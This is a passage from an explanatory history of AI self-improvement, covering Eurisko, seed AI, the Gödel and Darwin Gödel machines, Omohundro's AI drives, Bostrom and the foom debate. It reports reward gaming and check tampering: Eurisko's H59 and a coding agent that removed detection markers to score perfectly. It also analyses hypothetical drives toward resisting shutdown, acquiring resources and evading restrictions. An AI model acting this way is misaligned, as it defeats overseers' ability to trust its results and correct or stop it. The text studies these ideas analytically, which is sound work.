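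They found this kind of cheating hard to prevent, because the heuristics had full access to Eurisko's code and could alter any safeguard. They eventually set aside a small amount of code that the rest of the system could not change. According to another new heuristic, all machine-made heuristics were terrible and should be deleted, and that heuristic happened to be among the first Eurisko deleted.

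Eurisko kept whatever scored well, so a rule like H59, which raised its own score, did better than one that did useful work. H59 didn't need to want credit for this to happen. Eurisko's effort to improve itself didn't come from a desire either. The program worked on heuristics because Lenat had made them one of the subjects it explored, alongside fleets and circuits.

### Seed AI

Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, thought the field had dropped Eurisko too soon. In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky 2002; published as a book chapter in 2007), he concedes that Lenat's results were controversial and perhaps mildly exaggerated, but calls them unprecedented. He was surprised that almost nobody had reused the idea of heuristics that modify themselves, and thought researchers had treated Eurisko as a failed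 theory of intelligence when they could have treated it as a useful component.

His own proposal was *seed AI*, an AI that would begin below human level and be designed from the start to understand and improve its own code. He first set it out at length in *General Intelligence and Seed AI* (2001). The proposal depends on a contrast with evolution, which cannot plan ahead. A complex organ evolves only if its parts are useful for some other reason before they work together. Human ancestors therefore had very complicated brains long before they had general intelligence, and most of the brain's machinery evolved without its help.

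Because a programmer can design many parts to fit together from the beginning, Yudkowsky expected a successful project to start with crude versions of all the necessary parts, which together would make a "complete but imbecilic mind". Any intelligence this mind had, however slight, would be a tool for building more. The tool would be available early, but a very weak mind might be of no practical use to skilled programmers for many years.

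Yudkowsky distinguishes the *improver*, the process that makes changes, from the *content base*, the material it changes. Self-improvement is weak when the content base gets better but the improver stays much the same, and strong when the improver gets better too. Human science is mostly weak self-improvement, because scientists have added enormously to knowledge while using much the same brains. Eurisko combined weak and strong self-improvement. Its heuristics were both improver and content, but the process also relied on the control loop and Lenat's judgment, which did not improve along with them.

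He expected development to go through stages, with programmers doing most of the work at first, the AI gradually taking on more of it, and the AI eventually driving its own development. In the formula for machine ability, this is partly a rise in the machine's contribution and partly a rise in ability itself. While programmers still do most of the improving, the speed of progress depends mainly on them, so a fast or slow start would be weak evidence about the returns to machine effort.

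Yudkowsky warned against assuming exponential growth in the early stages, and wrote that self-improvement is "not a cheap way to achieve AI". The programmers still have to work out which parts a mind needs and build a working version of each, a task he said is always harder and deeper than it looks. He blamed earlier failures in AI on the search for one simple principle behind intelligence. Expecting a simple program to rewrite itself into a mind would repeat that mistake.

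He addresses returns directly in his later work on growth rates. These early texts mainly describe architecture, meaning what a program must contain before it can improve itself.

### What a seed AI would want

*Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) gives some support for reading seed AI as purely a feedback idea, with no motive involved. It lists reasons why AIs might pass the human level very quickly, including self-improvement, extra hardware and the speed of transistors compared with neurons. None of these depends on what an AI wants.

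But most of that work is about goals. "Friendly AI" is Yudkowsky's term for an AI that benefits humans and does not harm them, even after it has become far more capable than they are. In his design, Friendliness is the AI's only final goal. Everything else it pursues is a subgoal, which has value only because the AI predicts it will serve Friendliness. Self-improvement is one of these subgoals, because a more capable Friendly AI should be able to do more good.

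Self-improvement is most accurately described as a "designed subgoal", although the programmers need not add it as a separate goal. They design an AI that derives its subgoals from its predictions, and it adopts self-improvement as a subgoal if it expects that to help. By the same reasoning, it would reject a particular change if it expected that change to damage its Friendliness.

This is the drive reading's argument applied to a single goal. Omohundro later claimed that it works for almost any goal, including goals that nobody chose with care. Yudkowsky's book comes very close to this general version in an objection he attributes to an imagined sceptic. In it, someone asks an AI to solve the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem in mathematics, and the AI converts the whole solar system into computing hardware, exterminating humanity along the way. Computing power is not part of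 the AI's goal, but the AI acquires as much as it can because more would help it find a solution.

Yudkowsky replies that the story alarms people because everyone who hears it already knows the behaviour would be unfriendly. He adds that if an AI could fully understand what they know, its designers might not have to compromise between usefulness and safety. He does not use the story to predict how AIs in general will behave.

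He also dismissed Good's worry about a selfish machine, arguing that selfishness is an evolved trait that an AI would not have unless someone put it there. This argument rules out Good's machine that wants to keep its job, but not the machine in the Riemann story, which needs no selfishness to act as it does. The early writing on seed AI therefore did involve a motive, and Yudkowsky expected the designers to choose the goal behind it.

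### Schmidhuber's Gödel machine

In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a much stricter test for changes a program makes to itself. His *Gödel machine*, named after the logician Kurt Gödel, may rewrite any part of its own software, but only after proving that the rewrite is worth making.

The machine starts with an ordinary problem-solving program and a second program that searches for proofs. The designers also supply a utility function and a set of axioms. The utility function measures what the machine is trying to achieve, usually the total reward it can expect from now until the end of its life. The axioms describe the hardware, the machine's own initial software and what its designers know about the environment. The process then has three steps:

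1. The proof searcher works through possible proofs about possible rewrites.
2. It looks for a proof that U(rewrite now) > U(keep searching), where U is the expected utility of each course of action.
3. If it finds one, the machine carries out the rewrite, and the new software takes over.

The comparison in the second step is demanding because U(keep searching) includes the possibility of finding a better rewrite later. A rewrite must therefore be better than waiting, as well as better than the present software. The proof must also account for everything the new software will do, including any further rewrites. So the machine may even replace its proof searcher, as long as it first proves that the replacement serves the present utility function.

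Schmidhuber showed that every rewrite the machine accepts is optimal in this sense, if its axioms are true and consistent. Eurisko had no such guarantee. In Schmidhuber's machine, a trick like H59's would fail unless it really raised expected utility as the axioms define it. But the guarantee covers only the rewrites that the machine accepts, and does not ensure that it will find any. Gödel showed that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic contains true statements that it cannot prove, so the machine may never be able to accept some good rewrites. In practice, proofs about complicated software in an uncertain world are also extremely hard to find. The design therefore establishes very little about how fast self-improvement would go.

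The Gödel machine also combines the two readings. Its utility function can represent almost any goal, and the machine accepts changes because they serve that goal, as Omohundro's goal-directed agent would. But a Gödel machine with a utility function for chess searches for better software because Schmidhuber's design includes a proof searcher, whereas Omohundro argues that a chess-playing agent would begin such a search on its own.

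### Testing in place of proof

In 2025 Jenny Zhang, Shengran Hu and colleagues replaced proof with experiment in the *Darwin Gödel Machine*. They reasoned that most useful changes to a program are impossible in practice to prove beneficial, but fairly easy to try and measure.

The Darwin Gödel Machine improves coding agents, each made up of a large language model and ordinary software that gives the model instructions, lets it read and edit files, and organises its work. The system starts with one simple agent in an archive. It repeatedly picks an agent from the archive, has that agent study its own failures and edit its own software, and tests the modified copy on programming tasks. Copies that still work and can still edit code join the archive. The system favours agents with high scores and few descendants, but it keeps weaker ones too, because a poor agent sometimes leads to a good one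 several steps later.

| Test | First agent | Best agent found |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench (fixing real faults in existing software) | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Polyglot (exercises in several programming languages) | 14.2% | 30.7% |

The improvements included better tools for viewing and editing files, and a procedure that generates several solutions and chooses the best one. The agents wrote these changes themselves, though a human engineer might make the same ones.

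The researchers also ran a version in which the original agent made all the modifications, so the agents got better at the tests but the improver stayed the same. This version did worse than the full system, which is direct evidence of feedback because the same process achieved more when improved agents made the modifications. The comparison does not give a value for p, because scores cannot go above 100% and a gain of thirty percentage points on a test does not translate into any particular gain in the ability to improve AI.

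The language model, which does most of the reasoning, stayed the same throughout, as did the tests and the procedure for choosing agents from the archive. The researchers decided to start the process, paid for it and set the number of rounds. In Yudkowsky's terms, only part of the improver improved. An agent that writes better tools for a fixed model will probably run out of useful tools to write, just as the self-applied program in Yampolskiy's example runs out of inefficiencies to remove. To avoid that limit, the system would also have to train better models, which are far more expensive to produce and take far longer to test.

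The problem of H59 also recurred. In a separate experiment, the researchers asked the system to stop agents from falsely reporting that they had used a tool, and they inserted markers to detect such reports. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers. Eurisko's designers had protected some of their code against such tampering forty years earlier. Testing is much more practical than proof, but a process that accepts whatever scores well needs a test that the program cannot change.

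### Hall and the "bootstrap fallacy"

The objection that self-improving programs always stall was decades old by the time the Darwin Gödel Machine appeared. Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, examines this objection, which its supporters call the "bootstrap fallacy". They hold that it is a mistake to think a machine could improve itself without limit, because every attempt to build such a learning program has stopped improving at a disappointingly low level.

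Hall begins his history of self-improving programs with the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which helped to found AI as a field. The proposal listed self-improvement as one of its seven topics and predicted that a truly intelligent machine would probably engage in it. This prediction came before Good described an intelligence explosion, but the passage gives no reason why machines would improve themselves. In the half century of attempts that followed, programs that learned from experience could not learn outside a fixed area, and general programs "learned" only when someone programmed them. Hall thinks that AM and Eurisko came closest to improving themselves.

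Hall then asks whether there could be a level of ability above which a program can improve itself without limit. He calls this *universality*, by analogy with universal computers, which can carry out any computation given enough time and memory. Human-level AI would not necessarily reach it, because people might build an AI as intelligent as themselves, and it might build another just as intelligent, without either being able to build a more intelligent one. Speed isn't enough either. Hall assumes that computers would become 1,000 times faster in the decade after the first human-level AI. The same software could then read a book in one second, but it might still be unable to understand anything it couldn't understand before.

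Failed programs are only part of the case against universality. Animals learn, but every species has a ceiling, and chimpanzees will never build even a chimpanzee-level AI. People do not go through runaway self-improvement either. A theoretical argument concerns *inductive bias*, the assumptions a learner relies on when it generalises from examples. Strong assumptions make learning fast but restrict what the learner can discover, while weak ones leave it too many possibilities to search. By this argument, any learning system fast enough to be useful would be limited.

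One of Hall's several replies bears directly on Eurisko. Evolution also searches for structures and builds on what it finds, so the number of possibilities should have overwhelmed it at about the stage of single cells, as it overwhelmed AM. It did not, which suggests that there is some way to keep such a search manageable. This was a reason to keep looking, but nobody knew what the method was.

The argument Hall finds most compelling is based on the scientific community. An individual scientist has a limited memory and lifespan and sometimes fixed ideas, but the community does not appear to have any upper limit on what it can learn. Different scientists start from different assumptions, and over time the community finds some that fit the world. If engineers can build one machine with human-level intelligence, they can build many and organise them like scientists. Hall concludes that universality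 is possible and that the scientific community is an example of it.

This is a good answer to the claim that unlimited improvement is impossible in principle. But "does not appear" is weaker than "does not", because a few centuries of science cannot show that progress will never stop. The argument also does not establish how fast improvement would happen. A universal learner could follow the slowing p = 0.5 path of the growth formula, so someone could accept Hall's whole argument about universality and still doubt Good's explosion. Hall points to exponential progress in science and technology, but that progress also reflects growth in the number of scientists and their spending.

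Hall expected a slower takeoff than other writers feared. He suggested that the average human mind might fall just below universality, and that a research scientist needs an IQ of about 140. A much faster machine with an IQ of 100 might simply get a lot of work done. Unlimited feedback would require a whole community of machines at the level of research scientists. He also thought that the first human-level AIs would be secretaries and truck drivers rather than programmers, because automatic programming was one of the least developed parts of AI. He was badly wrong about the order, since the Darwin Gödel Machine relies on programming skill. His claim that a community is needed does not depend on that forecast, and the Darwin Gödel Machine's archive gives it some support. The system also did worse when Zhang and colleagues kept only the latest agent.

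## Self-improvement becomes something an AI wants, 2007 to 2014

Omohundro's company, Self-Aware Systems, was one of a few groups trying to make self-improving programs in 2007. In September of that year he spoke about how such programs would behave at the Singularity Summit, a conference in San Francisco. In *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk* (Omohundro, 2007), he defined a self-improving AI as a system that understands its own behaviour and can change itself to improve. He added that any system that acts rationally will want to improve itself, so his conclusions would apply to all AIs and not only to special programs such as Eurisko. Within months, he had made this remark the starting point of his argument.

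### From self-improving programs to all AIs

A program that keeps rewriting itself may soon become something its makers don't understand, but Omohundro thought economics could help predict its behaviour. In the theory John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern developed in the 1940s, a rational agent has a utility function, as a Gödel machine does, and beliefs about the likely results of each action. It chooses the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average utility of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

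Most AI systems do not work like this, but Omohundro argued that self-improvement would push them all in this direction, because an agent that departs from the theory can waste resources. His example is someone who prefers San Francisco to Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco, and Palo Alto to Berkeley. That person could keep driving around the three cities, using up time and fuel without being better off. Evolution corrects such faults only in situations that animals meet. Omohundro remembered a bird that attacked its own reflection in a car bumper every day for a month. A self-improving system could look for its faults in advance and remove them.

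He then derived four drives. A rational system will try to use its resources more efficiently, preserve itself, acquire more resources, and find new ways of reaching its goals. In the abstract of *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence* (Omohundro, 2007), the paper behind the talk, self-improvement is the cause of these drives rather than one of them. In this version of the argument, a system that never started to improve itself would not necessarily have them.

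Omohundro closed this gap in a lecture at Stanford University six weeks later. Most of *Stanford Computer Systems Colloquium Talk* (Omohundro, 2007) is about software. He said that people write it badly and slowly, at about nine lines of working code a day on a large project, and he wanted programs to write it instead. A self-improving system would need formal models of its own code and hardware, and the ability to change every part of itself. No such system existed. He argued that any sufficiently powerful AI will want to become self-improving, in reply to listeners who might think the subject mattered only to a few small start-ups. An AI has goals, he said, and improving itself makes every later action more effective.

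*The basic AI drives* (Omohundro, 2008) moves self-improvement to the first step. It starts with goal-seeking systems, argues that they will have drives to model their own operation and to improve themselves, and derives the other drives from there. The new order also avoids circular reasoning. If self-improvement makes systems rational, and only rational systems want to improve themselves, it is hard to see how the process begins. The 2008 argument requires only a system with goals and enough foresight to consider the consequences of its actions. Such a system might notice one helpful change to its code, and later changes could make it more rational.

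Omohundro quoted Good's 1965 passage in both of his 2007 talks to show how much was at stake. Good had left open whether a machine that could design a better one would actually do so. Omohundro's argument addresses that question, though he didn't present it as a repair to Good's.

### The chess-playing robot

Omohundro's main example is a robot whose only goal is to win as many chess games as possible. He chose it because it sounds harmless. At a 2008 conference in Memphis, an earlier speaker on military robots had joked that some of the audience might prefer to hear about chess machines. Omohundro told the audience that chess machines could be dangerous too.

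The robot looks ahead and chooses the actions that lead to the most wins. Some of these actions are moves on the board, but others change the robot's own software or hardware. Omohundro (2013) explains in *Rational agents have universal drives* that the robot has to discover and install a better search algorithm only once, but benefits from it for the rest of its life. The total benefit is therefore greater if it makes the improvement earlier.

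This argument depends on how much time the robot has. Suppose it wins half its games and could rewrite its search algorithm to win 60%, but the rewrite takes as long as playing 100 games. If the robot has time for 1,000 games, the rewrite leaves time for 900 and produces 540 wins instead of 500. If it has time for only 500, the rewrite produces 240 wins instead of 250, so the robot should keep its current algorithm. The two options are equal at 600 games. A robot that cares only about winning a game this afternoon has no reason to spend a week improving its algorithm.

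The robot also has reasons to be careful, since a change might damage it or alter its goal. Omohundro therefore expected such a system to study itself in detail before changing anything, and to want its goal stated explicitly so that later versions would keep serving it. The robot would resist a programmer's attempt to make it play checkers as well, because checkers would take time away from chess.

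The robot could fail in much the same way as Eurisko's H59, the rule that took credit for other rules' discoveries. The robot presumably keeps a count of its wins in memory. If its goal is to make that number as large as possible, it can simply increase the number and stop playing. Omohundro thought designers could avoid this by stating the goal in terms of what they want to happen in the world. That is the right distinction, but it is hard to put into practice. Lenat also wanted useful heuristics, but Eurisko still had to judge them by a score it could alter.

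The robot's other drives follow from the same reasoning. It resists being switched off, because a robot that is off wins no games. It wants more computing power, and money for chess books and tutors, and nothing in its goal forbids it to rob a bank or break into other computers. Self-improvement had earlier been the source of the drives, but in the 2013 version it is one of several. It comes last and means a complete redesign, separate from ordinary gains in efficiency. Omohundro later reduced the chess argument to a single sentence in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), which covers only resistance to being switched off and omits self-improvement.

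Omohundro called forbidding the robot to improve itself "a hopeless task". If people denied it access to its own code, he argued, it would treat the barrier as a problem to solve. It could write a separate program with the new design, hire someone to do what it could not, or run improved code in a layer on top of the old code. He thought that even a built-in revulsion to changing its own code would fail, because the robot could build another system to do the work.

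This seems to conflict with his definition of a drive as a tendency that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". If designers can counteract a drive by choosing the goal carefully, it is unclear why a revulsion would not be enough. The revulsion probably fails because it applies only to editing the code, so the robot still has reason to seek better chess by some other route. A goal that counted against greater ability itself could counteract the drive. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* gives the examples of an AI that aims to use as few resources as possible and one that aims to be as unintelligent as possible. Few developers would want to build either, which gives some support to Omohundro's claim about "almost all AIs".

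### Bostrom's exceptions

Bostrom's 2012 paper made the argument more general and more cautious. It discusses five convergent instrumental goals: self-preservation, keeping one's present goals, cognitive enhancement, better technology and more resources. Cognitive enhancement is included because better reasoning tends to produce better decisions. Bostrom expects it to be an instrumental goal for "many types of intelligent agent", a weaker claim than Omohundro's.

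Omohundro and Bostrom differ most over irrationality. Omohundro expected a self-improving system to remove its inconsistencies because someone could exploit them, for example by offering it a series of bets that it would accept and be certain to lose overall. Bostrom replied that an agent loses little by having inconsistent beliefs if it never meets such a bookmaker or refuses to bet, and that it could spend the effort of removing them on something else. Omohundro had allowed for this, saying that a system would eliminate its irrationalities if doing so did not take too much effort. But he treated the effort as a minor obstacle to full rationality, whereas Bostrom thought it could be a reason for an agent to remain partly irrational.

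Bostrom gives the sea squirt as an example of an animal that gives up brainpower it no longer needs. Its larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, then attaches itself permanently and digests part of its own brain. An agent might also have a goal that involves not knowing certain facts, or others might trust its commitments more if it is less able to calculate its way out of them. If reliable advice can replace intelligence, as Bostrom suggests, an AI that can consult a more capable AI has less reason to improve itself.

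Bostrom thinks a rational agent would value cognitive enhancement very highly if its goals were fairly unbounded, so that it could always use more ability, and if it were in a position to become the first superintelligence. It might then gain a decisive advantage over everyone else and shape the future as it preferred. This is the case where Bostrom's argument for a motive is strongest, but the motive depends on high returns to improvement. An agent that expected to improve by 20% and then stop could not expect to get that far ahead of its rivals.

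A limited goal does not necessarily remove the incentive. Bostrom imagines an agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could keep acquiring resources to recheck the count. It would have reason to do this only if rechecking had no relevant downside and it had nothing better to do. Self-improvement always takes some time and may put the agent's goals at risk, so even a small downside could outweigh the tiny benefit of one more check.

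Chapter 7 of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the argument and its qualifications to many more readers. An earlier chapter gives a separate equation for the speed of takeoff. A review of the book on the website of IEET, a technology ethics institute, compares convergent instrumental goals to what the philosopher Daniel Dennett calls "good tricks" in evolution. Eyesight, for example, is useful in nearly all environments, and unrelated groups of animals have evolved it repeatedly. The comparison makes convergence easy to understand. However, Bostrom's agents have to recognise that something is useful and then pursue it, whereas natural selection can favour eyesight without any animal knowing that it is useful.

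### Two explanations in one definition

In *Why We Need Friendly AI*, a short article for the philosophy journal *Think*, Muehlhauser and Bostrom (2014) begin their explanation of recursive self-improvement with an AI's motives. They argue that advanced AIs will have instrumental goals to preserve themselves, acquire resources and improve themselves, because these help with almost any final goal. Therefore, once people build an AI as good as themselves at designing AI systems, they may start a rapid, "AI-motivated cascade" of improvement. In this cascade, each improvement makes the AI better at improving itself, and it quickly surpasses the human level.

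The first part of this answer explains why an AI would take part in recursive self-improvement, and only the last part describes the process as Good or Yampolskiy would have understood it. Muehlhauser and Bostrom make the motive look like part of the process by putting the two together. Two years earlier, Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) had left the motive out. They defined an intelligence explosion as a chain of events in which human-level AI leads, fairly rapidly, to systems far more capable than humanity as a whole. That definition would cover an explosion in which people gave all the instructions.

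The combined version also has the same gap as Good's argument. A motive and enough skill would let an AI start improving itself, but its abilities would rise rapidly only if each round of improvement was short and brought large gains. Muehlhauser and Bostrom don't argue separately for either condition, perhaps because they had only a few pages and were writing for a general audience.

They give another reason to expect a sudden change, one that doesn't depend on an AI's motives. If computing power keeps getting cheaper while the software for general intelligence proves very difficult to write, then by the time someone writes it, there could be enough cheap hardware to run more copies than there are people, at thousands or millions of times human speed. They call this a *computing overhang*. People could cause the sudden change simply by running the copies, even if no copy ever improved itself.

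### What the drive reading changed

In Good's account, people put the machine to work on its successor, and in Solomonoff's they keep buying more machines. If self-improvement is a drive, the AI starts improving itself without being told to. People still have to decide to build and run the AI, but that earlier decision may not seem to be about self-improvement. Omohundro imagines a programmer who thinks he is writing a chess program and finds that it is trying to avoid being shut off.

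The argument also came to cover far more systems. Yudkowsky's seed AI needed designers who built it to understand its own code, whereas Omohundro expected an AI without a good model of itself to try to create one. This gives more systems a motive to improve themselves, but not necessarily the ability. Almost any change to Lenat's long heuristics broke them, and a wish to improve would not have made the code easier to change. An ordinary AI might not know how to redesign itself, although its makers might help by giving it better tools for some other purpose.

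Unlike Solomonoff's equations, the argument now depended on the AI having certain kinds of goals. The goal has to concern the future, because an improvement uses resources before it brings any benefit. The improvement also has to leave the goal intact, or the improved system will use its greater ability for something else. Bostrom considers keeping the same goals even more fundamental than survival, since a software agent could let one copy of itself disappear if another copy had the same goals.

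Philosophers disagree about whether a rational agent must protect its goals. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, by Helena Ward, Jen Semler and a co-author, argues that instrumental rationality does not require this. If so, an AI could rationally accept an improvement that changed what it wanted, and its present goal would be a poor guide to what it would do after several rounds of self-improvement.

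The proposed remedy changed as well. Omohundro thought it better to accept that AIs would improve themselves and make sure they had good goals. He compared the designers to the founders of the United States, who had a vision of how they wanted to live and wrote a constitution to make it real. By 2013 he wanted laws and enforcement for AI systems too. Muehlhauser and Bostrom also favoured designing the AI's goals. They doubted that people could keep a superhuman AI confined. Even if one team managed it, they argued, other teams would probably not be far behind and might be less careful. They still thought confinement could be useful as an extra precaution during development.

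If an AI is looking for ways around every restriction, it makes sense to work on its goals first. But well-designed goals do not stop people from telling an AI to work on its successor. Limits on computing power, or compulsory pauses between rounds of improvement, would slow the process whether people or machines had started it, as long as the machines could not evade them. Writers who thought an AI's drives fully explained self-improvement had less reason to study such limits.

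### Wanting to improve and being able to

An AI can have a strong reason to improve itself and still gain little from trying, as one of Omohundro's own examples suggests. In his Stanford lecture, he described the trade-off between a program's size and its speed. A larger program can run faster by storing more answers in advance, but each increase in size usually helps less than the one before, and there is a limit to how fast any program of a given size can do the task. These limits apply to a fixed task such as sorting a list. Designing better AI may not have similar limits, but that does not follow from an AI's wish to improve.

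The chess robot's choices also depend on the returns to self-improvement. Suppose it can rewrite itself several times, each rewrite takes as long as 100 games, and each adds half as much to its win rate as the one before.

| Rewrite | Win rate before | Win rate after | Rewrite pays if the robot has time for more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 50% | 60% | 600 games |
| Second | 60% | 65% | 1,300 games |
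| Third | 65% | 67.5% | 2,700 games |

A robot with time for 2,000 games should do the first two rewrites and then stop, because by then it has time for only 1,800 games. It still prefers more wins to fewer. Omohundro's theory predicts this. He argued that a rational system divides its resources so that a little more would do equal good in every use, and that at some point acting is worth more than further planning. So a rational agent's effort to improve itself depends on the returns it expects, and its drive to improve may fade as those returns fall.

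It is also uncertain whether a system would act on the reason. Bostrom says that the more intelligent an agent is, the more likely it is to recognise its instrumental reasons, so he concentrates on superintelligent agents. This is awkward for an argument that is supposed to explain how an AI becomes superintelligent, because the motive is most certain in systems that already are. Muehlhauser and Bostrom start their cascade with an AI as good as people at AI design, which could presumably see that a better version of itself would be useful. Whether it would act on this depends on whether it has long-term goals of its own or only carries out the task it is given.

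Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The Fantasies Around Basic AI Drives* (2018) makes a similar point in objecting to the chess example. It argues that a chess program's goal has meaning only within the *search space* its programmers defined, which is the set of positions and moves it can consider. More computing power lets the program look further ahead in the game, but the program never considers protecting its power supply, because that is not a chess move. This is true of ordinary chess programs, but Omohundro defines his robot as a system that chooses among actions in the world. He said that it did not matter whether a system used neural networks, theorem provers or some other method, but his argument applies only if the system plans its actions in the world in this way. Many AI systems do not, so "any AI" is too broad.

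*AI prediction case study 5* classifies Omohundro's claim as resting on philosophical argument and expert judgement, which is fair because his work offers no experiments. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, Salib (2024) questioned whether an AI's incentives favour self-improvement.

### What the mathematics covers

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, tried to state the argument mathematically in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (2016). Their model divides the universe into regions, each in some state. An agent acts in each region, and many of its actions need resources. The agent values the final state of each region separately, adds up these values, and always chooses a strategy with the highest possible total.

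Their main theorem concerns a region that the agent does not care about. If the agent can extract resources there without using up anything it needs elsewhere, and those resources would let it achieve a better result in the other regions, then every optimal strategy takes resources from that region. A further theorem extends this to an agent that cares about the region a little, provided the gain elsewhere is greater than the most it could lose there.

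They illustrate this with a toy universe made of bits, each of which is 0, 1 or permanently disordered. The agent can "burn" an ordered bit, which disorders it and yields one unit of energy, and can spend a unit to turn a 0 into a 1. It wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about. If a region it does not care about has four ordered bits, and a region it cares about has four 0s, the agent can burn the four bits and turn every 0 into a 1. If people lived in the burned region, their preferences about it would make no difference to the agent.

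Benson-Tilsen and Soares conclude that the model validates Omohundro's intuitions. It supports his claim about resources for agents that always find the best strategy, but this assumption makes it unsuitable for studying self-improvement, because such an agent cannot get better at finding strategies. The model can represent a new technology as a resource that makes more actions available, but the agent choosing among those actions stays the same.

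They acknowledge that "intelligence enhancement" is awkward to analyse in the model because it keeps the agent separate from its environment. They suggest a crude substitute in which the agent can normally act only once every hundred turns, but can act more often if it acquires certain resources. This would represent buying more computing power, which Yampolskiy does not count as recursive self-improvement. They also suggest extending the model to agents with limited reasoning ability, which might have an incentive to become more rational, but leave this for future research.

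## The argument over growth rates, 2006 to 2014

The older argument about growth rates continued after Omohundro published his account of AI motives. Yudkowsky, Chalmers and Bostrom all knew the case for such motives, and Yudkowsky and Bostrom had written about AI goals at length. But when they asked how fast a machine would improve, they mostly left its goals aside and looked at how much one improvement would help produce the next.

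### A pile of uranium bricks

Yudkowsky (2006) suggested that an AI might make a huge jump in intelligence once it reached "some threshold of criticality". He made the suggestion in a draft of *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a chapter for a book on global catastrophes, and used the history of nuclear physics to illustrate it. In 1933, when physicists needed hours or weeks of work to split a handful of nuclei, the physicist Ernest Rutherford said that anyone who hoped to get power from splitting atoms was "talking moonshine". Nine years later Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago started the first self-sustaining nuclear reaction. If AI has a similar threshold, slow progress in AI research would be a poor guide to what happens after it.

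When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons that can split other atoms. The *multiplication factor*, k, is the average number of new neutrons each neutron produces. Yudkowsky compares a neutron to an improvement in an AI, and k to the number of further improvements of similar size that each improvement makes possible. The table shows successive generations starting from 1,000 neutrons, for one value of k just below 1 and one just above.

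| Generations | Neutrons if k = 0.9994 | Neutrons if k = 1.0006 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | about 550 | about 1,800 |
| 5,000 | about 50 | about 20,000 |
| 10,000 | 2 or 3 | about 400,000 |

The two cases look almost the same after one generation, but the small difference compounds, so one reaction dies out and the other grows until something stops it.

Below the threshold, one neutron still leads on average to 1/(1 − k) neutrons in all, counting itself, which is 2 when k is 0.5, 10 when k is 0.9 and 100 when k is 0.99. Similarly, an AI below the threshold could multiply its engineers' work many times, but its progress would dwindle after they stopped. Chalmers's shrinking sequence, in which each gain is half the one before, corresponds to k = 0.5.

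Fermi's team passed the threshold on purpose and very slowly. As Yudkowsky recounts in his 2013 report on returns, they drew a neutron-absorbing rod out of the pile a few inches at a time, and at each step the neutron level rose and then settled. Fermi then ordered the rod out another twelve inches and predicted that this time the level would keep rising. It doubled every two minutes for 28 minutes, a roughly 16,000-fold increase, and the team shut the reaction down.

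For this pile k was 1.0006. The reaction grew so slowly because about 0.6% of the neutrons came late, from the breakdown of the fragments that the split atoms left behind. The neutrons released at once, called prompt neutrons, had a k of only 0.9946, too low to keep the reaction going without the late ones. If the prompt neutrons alone had reached 1.0006, the reaction rate would have doubled every tenth of a second. Doubling takes about 1,150 generations at that k in both cases, but the average generation lasted about a tenth of a second in Fermi's pile and would have lasted about a ten-thousandth of a second in the faster one. Predicting the speed of growth therefore requires both k and the generation time, which Ord later called a neglected parameter of intelligence explosions.

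The threshold at k = 1 separates growth from decay, while the one at p = 1 in the growth formula separates growth that speeds up in percentage terms from growth that slows down. If k stays constant above 1 and the generations don't get shorter, growth is exponential, which is the p = 1 case. An explosion in the stronger sense would need k to rise or the generations to shorten as the AI improved.

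Yudkowsky wrote in 2013 that he was not arguing by analogy, and he pointed out two ways the comparison fails. First, Fermi understood neutrons well enough to calculate that the pile would become critical between its 56th and 57th layers of bricks, but nobody understood intelligence well enough to make a similar calculation for an AI. Second, a rational agent will look for a way around an obstacle, whereas uranium bricks do not try to push a control rod back out. This second difference is a short version of Omohundro's argument. It concerns how hard the reaction would be to stop and has no bearing on the value of k.

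The 2006 chapter also considers AIs that choose not to improve beyond a fixed point. Yudkowsky thought they would offer no protection unless they could defeat AIs without such a limit or prevent people from building them. He compared this to dealing cards from a deck, where the ace of clubs eventually turns up. On this view, the reluctance of most AIs hardly matters if one is willing to keep improving.

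### UberTool and the local explosion

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, doubted that one AI could pull so far ahead of everyone else. He and Yudkowsky argued about it in a long series of blog posts in late 2008. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts and some of their comments. "Foom" is slang for an AI improving its own abilities very quickly.

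Hanson started with ordinary tools. One type may help people improve a second, which helps them improve a third, which helps them improve the first. When these cycles are short and the links are strong, a whole set of tools can improve together in a burst. Such bursts usually run out quickly, and Hanson thought no more than three in human history had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

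Hanson then imagined a company called UberTool that asks investors for millions to push a set of tools through a burst like this. It would sell a few minor patents but keep its main improvements for its own team of tool developers. Eventually its costs would be so low that it could enter and dominate most industries. He asked what it would take to convince an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance of working.

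Yudkowsky replied that UberTool would need an innovation on the scale of animal brains, human brains, farming and industry, and he thought farming set too low a standard. He saw no reason why an innovation that looked much larger than farming should have a smaller effect. This is a reasonable answer about UberTool, but it doesn't settle whether a self-improving AI would be an innovation of that size.

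Hanson compared the imaginary case with a real one. In 1962 the engineer Douglas Engelbart proposed using computers to create a rapidly improving set of tools for thinking and working. He then led a skilled team that used its own tools to build better ones. In 1968 the team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext, video conferencing and a form of email. Few groups have had such a head start on such a general technology. Yet Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. The tools had not made the team dramatically more productive, even at improving the tools themselves.

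Hanson doubted that the team had missed a few key ideas, or that a look ahead at modern software would have helped Engelbart much. He thought a good tool also needs thousands of small insights, which usually build up across a large community of makers and users. If AI is like this, a small project that keeps its discoveries to itself will fall behind a world that shares them.

Yudkowsky titled one of his later posts "Engelbart: Insufficiently Recursive". The title fits his earlier distinction between weak and strong self-improvement, since Engelbart's team could improve its tools but not the people using them. An AI that could improve its own reasoning would not have that limit.
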